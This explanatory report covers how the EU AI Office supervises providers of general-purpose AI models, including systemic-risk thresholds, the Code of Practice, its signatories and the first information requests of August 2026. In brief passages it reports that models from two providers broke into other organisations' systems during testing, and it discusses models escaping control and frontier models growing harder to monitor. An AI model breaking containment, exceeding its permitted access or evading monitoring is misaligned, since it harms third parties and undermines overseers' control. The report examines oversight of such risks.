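# How the EU AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, compared with hazardous-industry regulators

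## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot, and its rules are stricter for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers the models inside those products and sets stricter rules for more capable models. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it during the negotiations, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

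Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to investigate the companies that supply these models, order them to make changes and fine them. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Act defines the powers but gives the Office wide discretion over how readily to use them. How cooperative or strict the Office is, and what would justify either approach, therefore matters about as much as the text of the law.

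### Models, providers and systemic risk

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market. "Significant generality" is vague, but a recital to the Act gives a rule of thumb. A model should normally count if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission repeats this rule in its question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are far above that threshold.

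The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A developer based outside the EU, for example in San Francisco or Hangzhou, becomes a provider once it supplies its model in the EU. A company that keeps its model to itself and sells only a product built on it is normally a provider too, because the European Commission treats that as placing the model on the market. Businesses that merely fine-tune someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

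The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The harm must be able to spread widely through products built on the model, and it may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and models that escape their developers' control.

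The Act identifies these models partly by how much computation was used to train them. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The amendments of July 2026 left this presumption in place. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs well ahead, the Office can learn of a model before its training is finished.

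The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models at any given time, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by delegated act (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block). In early 2025 the Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed models above the threshold, at a training cost in the tens of millions of euros. By April 2026 Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to exceed it within months, and reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to which the Commission had not committed. An outdated threshold puts the heaviest duties on models that are no longer near the frontier, so the Office must either spread its attention thinly or choose among providers that the law treats alike.

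### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has the duties in *Article 53*, again in the European Commission's text:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
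- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on the AI Office's template.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

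Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under *Article 55*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. In outline, they must:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may create in the Union;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Commission is concerned about incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, AI-aided hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to their fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

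These obligations differ in how easily a supervisor can check them. An official can quickly establish whether a training summary exists, though perhaps not whether it is detailed enough. Competent engineers may disagree about whether a provider has done enough to mitigate the risk of a cyberattack, and Article 55 sets no figure for an acceptable level of risk. Most of a supervisor's room to be lenient or strict is therefore in judging mitigation.

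The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, is meant to clarify a provider's duties by setting out in some detail how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from about a thousand interested parties. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only models with systemic risk. A company that signs only part of the code still counts as a signatory.

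Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and, in practice, some leniency from the Office, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, can do that. Refusing to sign is lawful, but a provider that neither follows the Code nor meets such a standard has more to explain, because it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

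### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission. It belongs to the digital policy department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, in the portfolio of Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. It had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, according to Soares, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Office's officials do the supervising, and the Commission makes the formal decisions and imposes the fines.

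National authorities enforce most of the Act, but under *Article 88*, in activeMind.legal's copy, the Commission has exclusive powers over providers of general-purpose AI models and must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs help with its own cases can ask the Commission to use those powers, but it cannot fine a provider for breaching the model rules. The stated reason, in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of expertise gathered at Union level. This is sensible because the same model reaches all 27 member states, very few people know how to test one, and 27 separate investigations would compete for those people and might reach different answers.

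One drawback of centralisation is that the Commission, which decides on these fines, also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and most of the leading providers are American. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". This doesn't show that the Commission will be lenient with AI providers, but if it makes a mild decision, observers may find it hard to tell whether the technical case was weak or the timing was politically difficult.

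### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market from that day on. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not compel or fine anyone under these rules until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office spent that first year helping providers to comply, receiving information from them and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

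The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but postponed nothing for general-purpose AI models. Articles 51 to 55 on classification and duties, Articles 88 to 94 on supervision and Article 101 on fines did not change.

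The amendment widened the AI Office's remit over AI systems. The Office could already supervise a system whose provider had also made the underlying model. Only the Office can now supervise such systems, and this also applies when the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. A company therefore cannot avoid the Office's supervision of its chatbot by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The Office also now supervises the AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI systems in several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a Belgian start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, a Belgian authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office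 still supervises the model.

The Office received some strong powers over the systems in its remit. Its officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records and seal rooms. It can impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions on binding commitments and on non-compliance, and it must tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request. The articles on models provide for neither inspections of this kind nor daily penalties, so the Office can inspect a company's premises in the Union when investigating a chatbot, but not when investigating the model that runs it. The Office might still be able to use what it finds against the model's provider, since the amendment restricts the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act and the model rules are part of that Act. No court has ruled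 on this point.

Two smaller changes affect models more directly. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act; it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the assessment. The Act also now entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement, but it does not name a sum, and the funding is subject to the ordinary EU budget procedure.

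### From advice to punishment

The formal powers over a provider of a general-purpose AI model, in rising order of severity, are these:

1. Request information and documents (Article 91).
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92).
3. Require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

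The Office does not have to use these powers in order. A provider can face a fine just for ignoring an information request or refusing access to its model, as WSGR warns its clients. The Office can also talk to a provider without using any of them.

A regulator's enforcement style is its habitual mix of advice, negotiation, orders and penalties, and what makes it move from one to the next. Styles range from explaining the rule and coming back later to check for improvement, to fining the first breach. Hardly any regulator is at either extreme, and the same statute will usually allow several styles in between.

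Regulators can differ in whom they examine, how soon they use compulsory powers, what they publish and when they punish. The AI Office could check every provider's paperwork or spend nearly all its time on the few companies with the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, urged the second approach in Soares's report. An official can ask for the same test results in a friendly meeting or in a formal request, and the difference is what happens if the provider declines. A private dialogue may leave no public trace, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is being patient or doing nothing. A regulator can punish at the first breach, after the provider refuses to fix the problem, or only once somebody has come to harm.

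A regulator can be strict in some ways and lenient in others. It might, for example, demand documents at the first sign of trouble but hardly ever fine anyone, so calling it simply "soft" or "tough" would miss most of what it does.

The Office's statements before and around the time its powers took effect leaned towards cooperation. A Commission official told Soares that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and WSGR cites an AI Office document that describes technical compliance dialogues as the preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission asking for the opposite emphasis. Touzet argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That is plausible, since providers will learn from the early cases what they can get away with, and older regulators offer some evidence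 on whether companies and officials behave this way.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Britain's regulator of workplace safety and of many major industrial hazards. It publishes the method its inspectors use to decide how strictly to enforce the rules, so its choices can serve as a standard for judging the AI Office's.

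## Which providers get more time or more trust

How much pressure the AI Office can put on a provider depends partly on when its model reached the market and whether it has signed the Code of Practice. People call both the extension for older models and the Commission's promise to signatories a "grace period". They also use the phrase for the first twelve months after the rules started, which causes confusion. In 2025 the law firm King & Spalding wrote that the rules would start "with no grace period or pause", while *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) called the following twelve months a grace period. Both were right, because the duties began a year before the enforcement powers.

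### The year without enforcement

The one-year gap before enforcement, which ended on 2 August 2026, comes from Article 113 of the Act and helped signatories and non-signatories alike. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) said that the duties were still binding during the gap. It could already decide which models had systemic risk, and it expected any company training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks.

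The Office spent the year cooperating with providers. It encouraged informal contact while models were still in training, and it asked companies that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. According to the European Commission, its technical compliance dialogues aimed to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the approach "very cooperative". Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU, and so saw these dealings first-hand, but on behalf of companies that benefit from a gentle regulator.

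According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models signed the Code and began to implement it. But Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data, although a missing summary is about the easiest breach to spot. In August 2026 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had still published summaries with little detail or none at all, and that some companies had not answered the Office's informal questions about copyright, after a year of informal requests. Some of the missing summaries may not have been due yet, since older models have until 2027.

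Under the guidelines, the Commission will use fines from 2 August 2026 against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording suggests that the Commission cares more about whether a provider complies in August 2026 than about earlier lapses that the provider has since repaired.

### The good-faith promise to signatories

In July 2025 the Commission promised that if companies that signed the Code did not carry out every commitment immediately, the Office would not consider the Code broken and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Office would assume good faith and help them comply fully. The Commission made this promise in its questions and answers on the final version of the Code, quoted by the law firm Covington (2025). No article of the Act provides for this leniency; the Commission was announcing how it would use its discretion. In the same answer,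 it said it would enforce full compliance with fines from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission gave a looser version on another page, in its answers about how to sign. It wrote that the Office would "not necessarily" treat an unfinished commitment as a broken one, and it gave no end date. A company that signs in 2027 might try to rely on this, since there is no deadline for signing and the passage concerns the time "immediately after signing". That argument looks weak because the Commission's stated reason was that the Code had come out only recently, on 10 July 2025, and by 2027 that will no longer be true.

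The promise gave signatories little extra protection, because it covered the same twelve months in which the Commission could not fine anyone. It may still have mattered to a company worried about its reputation, or about how the Commission would later count the length of a breach. The Commission also said in its guidelines that it would give "particular consideration" to providers bringing out their first model with systemic risk, and it did not limit this to signatories.

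### The extension for older models

Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. It is the only one of these arrangements that postpones the duties themselves, and the only one still running. It applies whether or not the provider has signed the code of practice. In August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) was advising businesses to work out which of their models benefit from it.

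In its guidelines, the European Commission added that a provider need not retrain an older model, or make it unlearn material, if the provider cannot undo its past actions, if information about the training data no longer exists, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and training summary.

How long a provider has to comply depends heavily on what counts as the same model. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. On this reading, a company could take a base model that it first sold in early 2025, train it further, release the result in late 2026 and still have until August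 2027 to comply. A competitor that pre-trained a new model would have to comply from the day of release, even if its model were weaker.

The broad definition is sensible because, without it, every update might count as a new model and need a new file. But further training can make a model much more capable, so the extension may protect models far more capable than any on sale when the deadline was set. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

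### What a signature changes

A company signs the Code by submitting a form with a senior executive's signature, and it can withdraw at any time. The Office will concentrate on checking that signatories follow the Code, and the Commission promises them "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. The Commission may also count commitments under the Code in a provider's favour when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

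A provider that has not signed the Code must report to the Office how it intends to comply, a filing listed in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also expects it to show that its measures are adequate, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. These companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life, and the Office will typically want more detail, including about later modifications. The Commission's reason is that it knows less about how these companies comply.

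Signatories with the most capable models also submit a safety and security framework and a report on each model. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which gives them regular contact with their supervisor.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code as of September 2026. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find other ways to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

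The list of companies that have signed the Commission's AI Code has shrunk a little. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* put the initial number at about 26, and at least one early signatory, Accexible, no longer appears on the Commission's page.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. According to PPC Land, Meta did sign a different code in July 2026, on marking AI-generated content. That does not affect its duties as a provider of general-purpose models. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list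 of signatories either.

### One provider with two models

Suppose a company released Model A in the EU in February 2025 and Model B, from a new pre-training run, in March 2026. Both are above the threshold for systemic risk. When Model B comes out, its documents are in order, but the company will not finish the cybersecurity measures that Article 55 requires until October 2026.

If the company has signed the Code, Model A and any improved versions trained from it have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Model B has to comply from its release in March but doesn't. Until August the Commission cannot fine the company and has promised not to reproach it. Both protections end on 2 August, and for the next two months the company is in breach and could be fined. It helps the company that the Office already has its framework and model report, knows what the company has committed to do, and can ask why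 the cybersecurity work is late.

If the company had never signed, Model A's deadline would be the same. The company would still owe the same duties for Model B from March and would still be safe from fines until August, but it would have no promise that the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith. From August to October it would be in the same breach as if it had signed. It would also have to write its own account of how it protects the model, and it should expect more questions.

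After August 2026, then, signing gives the company no extra time for either model. It mainly affects how much the company must explain and how suspicious the Office is likely to be. If the company did not sign but sent the Office a frank gap analysis that included the October date, the Office would know about as much as if the company had signed, and harsher treatment would be hard to justify.

### Arguments for and against leniency

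The case for leniency in the first year is fairly strong. The Code came out only 23 days before the duties applied. There was no harmonised standard, and the Commission accepted that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might test models inconsistently. Protecting a model against theft can take months of engineering. A fine then would partly have punished companies for guessing wrong about what the law required.

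But this argument is strongest for the difficult duties. A company doesn't need a settled theory of catastrophic risk to fill in the Office's template for a training summary. The newness of the rules also doesn't explain why the Commission gave its promise only to signatories, since other providers had the same 23 days and the same lack of standards.

In the Commission's defence, signatories have said in writing what they will do, so the Office can compare their conduct with those commitments. With a non-signatory, it must first find out what the provider is doing before it can judge whether that is enough. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that visibly asking more of non-signatories will also give companies such as Meta a concrete reason to sign.

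Critics also dislike that incentive. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and can still sell its models in the EU. But the more the Office uses scrutiny to recruit signatories, the less voluntary the Code becomes. The need for information is a better reason to ask a non-signatory extra questions, but it justifies them only until the company has answered them properly.

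Another complaint is that a company's signature is a poor guide to its behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic are both full signatories, but IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported before August 2026 that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the EU needs the means to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties rely on those declarations. The letter's signatories include several civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

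The Commission can reply that it said it would monitor whether signatories follow the Code, and never offered to accept a signature as proof. That is a good answer if the monitoring actually happens. It seems reasonable for the Office to start with fewer questions for a company that has made detailed commitments, but the company should lose that advantage after a serious incident or an evasive reply.

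### How the Office has treated signatories since August 2026

The first formal information requests went out on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak (2026). The Commission did not name them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), so it is difficult to compare signatories with non-signatories. Only 22 companies, counting xAI, were on the list of signatories in September, so at least nine recipients were probably non-signatories. Nobody outside the Commission can say what share of all non-signatories received a request.

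Signing did not spare a company from questions. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, wrote that requests had reportedly gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which are covered by a signature. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen later confirmed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), those two companies had volunteered documents after their July incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies for more in November.

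Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office sent no request to some providers because it had been in very close dialogue with them over the previous months. She said it sent copyright questions to companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored its informal enquiries. These reasons concern conduct, so a non-signatory that talked to the Office and published its summary could in principle have avoided a request. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, but that difference follows from the Act and applies whether or not they signed.

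Signing may still have helped providers indirectly. During the first year, the Commission offered close collaboration "in particular" to signatories, which gave them a better chance of building the kind of dialogue that later kept some providers off the list. Whether Meta received more or harder questions than OpenAI is not public. Neither company immediately responded when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. The Commission could clarify this by publishing how many requests it sends to signatories and to non-signatories, which would reveal nothing about any company's models.

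## Requesting information from providers

The AI Office began with the mildest of its formal powers, the information request, which is a written demand for documents or answers. Providers are legally required to respond. The Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect. Article 91, the legal basis for these requests, has only five short paragraphs and leaves most of the practical choices to the Office.

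### How a request works

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission sends a formal request. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 91*, this dialogue is optional and has no set agenda, time limit or duty to keep a record. It is often useful because companies organise their safety documents differently, and an official who knows which documents exist can ask for them by name. But a company can also use the dialogue to stall, so the Office has to be willing to end it.

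The Commission may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require the provider to draw up, so a compliant provider can send it quickly. If a provider has nothing to send, that reveals a breach. The Commission may also demand any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 91 makes this power broad and contains no exception for trade secrets, but the power would not cover a question unrelated to the provider's duties.

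Officials need to phrase their questions carefully. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held since 1989 that a company must hand over facts and documents but need not admit to an infringement. The same rule probably applies to the AI Office's requests. Asking "Who can copy the model's weights?" is therefore legally safer than asking "Was your security good enough?", and it produces a more useful answer.

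Every request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum period for replying and does not mention extensions, so a provider can ask for more time but has no right to it. The deadlines in the August requests are not public. On 9 October Commissioner Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*), so at least some companies had replied within 46 days.

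The provider or its representative must answer a request for information. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. These rules matter for developers in the United States or China, whose only formal presence in the EU may be a firm they pay to represent them.

### Silence, misleading answers and the "second request"

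According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request does not risk a fine for its silence until the Commission has issued a new one. Mätzler gives the title of the letters as "Simple request for information", which seems to support this account.

The term "simple request" comes from other EU laws. Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission can choose between a simple request for information and a formal decision requiring it. It can fine a company for a false answer in both cases, but for not answering only after a decision.

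Instead of these two steps, the AI Act provides for one kind of request, which the provider "shall" answer under Article 91. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Neither article requires a second letter, and the Commission's detailed procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, don't appear to add one. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises those rules as covering model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, with no separate procedure for information requests. Virkkunen announced in June that answering requests would "become mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

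The second request is therefore best understood as optional for the Office, though the Office might have a good legal reason to send one. Article 91 requires it to warn a company about fines for bad answers but not about fines for failing to reply, as with a simple request under the Digital Services Act. A company that ignored a letter headed "simple request" could argue that it thought a reply was voluntary. The word "shall" makes that defence weak, but it might still persuade a court to reduce the fine. A second letter with an explicit warning would remove the defence altogether.

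The law does not require two steps, so the Office is choosing to be lenient when it sends a reminder to a company that has not responded. Observers can therefore use reminders to judge the Office's style. The Office should be able to explain why it gave one company a reminder and another a fine.

The Commission can fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading reply, as well as for breaking the underlying rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an honest company, the most worrying of these is the fine for an incomplete reply, because the vaguer the question, the harder it is to know whether the answer is complete.

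### The first requests

The requests of 24 August 2026 came in two sets. One set, on safety and security, went to some providers of the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

News reports sometimes mix up these requests. Reuters, in the article carried by Dunya News, wrote that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security and only later about copyright. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen in the week of the requests and fits what Mätzler reported about the extra Article 55 questions. The Reuters article also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, which is the Act's ceiling for banned practices, not for general-purpose AI models.

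Virkkunen described the safety strand in two speeches, which Constantin (2026) quotes or summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. In Dublin on 14 October she named the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

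Security includes theft and whether a model runs in an environment it cannot break out of. Virkkunen had told Euractiv in August that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, and how they protect the physical infrastructure. On external evaluation, the Commission asked how much access developers give outside testers and what they do with outside safety recommendations. On monitoring, it asked how they track what people do with a model once it is on the market.

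These are sensible topics to start with. A recall order can't retrieve stolen weights, because the thief can copy them indefinitely. If a developer gives outside testers little access, everyone has to rely on the developer's own tests. Some misuse becomes visible only after release, when millions of people try things the developer never thought of. Article 55 covers all three topics, at least in general terms.

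The copyright part is less ambitious and easier to judge. According to Digital Watch, open-source providers such as Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had published detailed training-data templates by January 2026. This makes it harder for a large company to claim that the template is too difficult to fill in.

Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that Chinese developers also received requests. This is some evidence that the Office does not limit its attention to companies that are easy to reach, though collecting a fine in China would be much harder than sending a request there.

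### Why some providers received nothing

Virkkunen explained that some providers were left out because there was already close dialogue with them. This fits an Agence Europe report, relayed by Cornelißen, that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office.

The Office used its formal power mostly where informal talks had not started or had failed. This approach was cooperative but fairly quick. The Office made no formal requests to companies that talked with it, but sent them to unresponsive companies within three weeks, when it could have continued informal contact for months. A request is still a mild measure. AFP, in an article published by The Star, called it a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

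Choosing recipients in this way saves work and gives every provider a reason to talk to the Office. It also has a drawback that the Office has not discussed publicly. Unlike an informal conversation, a formal request comes with a warning about fines for misleading answers. The Commission probably could not fine a company for giving an overly favourable account in a meeting. Providers in close dialogue with the Office may therefore face less legal risk than others when they describe their safety measures, and some of them may have the most dangerous models.

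Providers are also harder to compare if the Office gathers information about them in different ways. If it asks every provider of an advanced model the same ten questions, it can compare the answers and see who is behind. But when it learns about one company from a questionnaire and about another from a year of meetings, it may end up comparing how well they communicate. A short standard request to every provider with systemic-risk duties would fix this with little effort, and it need not imply distrust if everyone receives it.

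Dialogue does not exempt a company permanently, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when the Office sent them formal requests about their summer incidents.

Outsiders cannot check any of this properly, because the Commission has not named the recipients. It was more open in January 2024, when it sent requests to 17 companies under the Digital Services Act and named them all, as reported in The Star's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). Those companies were already on a public list of very large platforms and search engines, so naming them revealed little. The Commission might reasonably want to keep quiet about a security questionnaire, but it has less reason to do so for the copyright strand, because anyone can already see whether a company has published its training summary.

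### What can prompt a request

The Office can act without a complaint. Under Article 89, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, it may take the necessary actions to monitor providers, including checking whether they follow a code of practice they have signed. It can write to a company simply because a summary is missing from the company's website.

The Act gives members of the public no formal right to complain about a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's online *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about AI systems and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who believes that a developer ignored her copyright opt-out, for example, cannot use it, though she can still write to the Office.

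Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have the right to lodge a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. A complaint must name a contact point at the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them.

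Reports from downstream companies will probably work best for enforcing the duty to give those companies enough information about a model, since they know at once when the information is missing. They can't easily tell when a developer's internal safety process is weak. A start-up may also hesitate to report the company that supplies its most important component.

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to know about a weak safety process. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool has been available since the end of November 2025, so the Office could receive tips for eight months before it could compel anyone to answer questions about them. Whistleblowers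 can report in any official EU language. They can also remain anonymous, unlike people who use the public complaints tool, according to a guide to both tools by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

A tip from inside a provider can make a request far more precise. An official who knows that a security test in May went badly can ask for the report of that test. But anonymity gives limited protection when the tip concerns a meeting that only six people attended. An engineer in San Francisco also may not be able to rely on European law if her employer dismisses her.

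The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. At least a third of its members (20 of 60) must agree, and they act through a rapporteur, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may decline. The panel has also contributed questions to the requests that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

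It is unclear how much these channels have mattered so far. When Virkkunen described the August requests, she referred only to things the Office could see for itself, such as missing summaries and unanswered letters.

### How requests fail

A request can fail because the question is too broad. Suppose the Office asks a developer to "describe the measures that protect the model against theft". The company can send a glossy policy document or 4,000 pages of internal files, and either would be a fair response. A better request would ask for:

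- a list, by job role, of everyone able to copy the model's weights on 1 September 2026;
- the report of the most recent test in which hired attackers tried to steal them;
- any recommendation in that report that the company had not carried out, with its reasons.

The second version takes the company less time to answer and is much harder to answer evasively, though it requires officials who know what to ask. It is also legally safer. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information that the Commission had sent to the German company HeidelbergCement in a competition case, because the Commission had explained the demand's purpose too vaguely. A company facing an unfocused request under the AI Act would have a similar argument.

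Officials can ask narrow questions only about problems they already suspect, so the Office probably needs a few open questions in the first round and narrow ones in the next. The "simple" August letters therefore make some sense as a first round, provided that a second follows.

Some answers are precise, but the AI Office cannot check them remotely. If a developer writes that its models run in sealed test environments with no route to the internet, the Office cannot tell from the answer whether the claim is true, knowingly false or an honest mistake. Honest mistakes may be the most common of the three, because a company can believe that its containment works until a model gets out.

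Answers also become outdated. A developer might truthfully describe how it monitors one model, then release a more capable successor two months later. The original answer was correct when given, so it provides no grounds for a fine, and Article 91 does not require the developer to update it. According to Uuk, by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Monitoring had been one of the three safety topics only three months earlier.

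When the Office requests information, it could also ask the provider what would make the answer out of date. A provider could state, for example, that its answer holds for a named model version and for any update that leaves the monitoring tools unchanged. Officials would then know when to ask again. Signatories of the Code already have to update their reports on each model, but this doesn't help the Office with companies that haven't signed.

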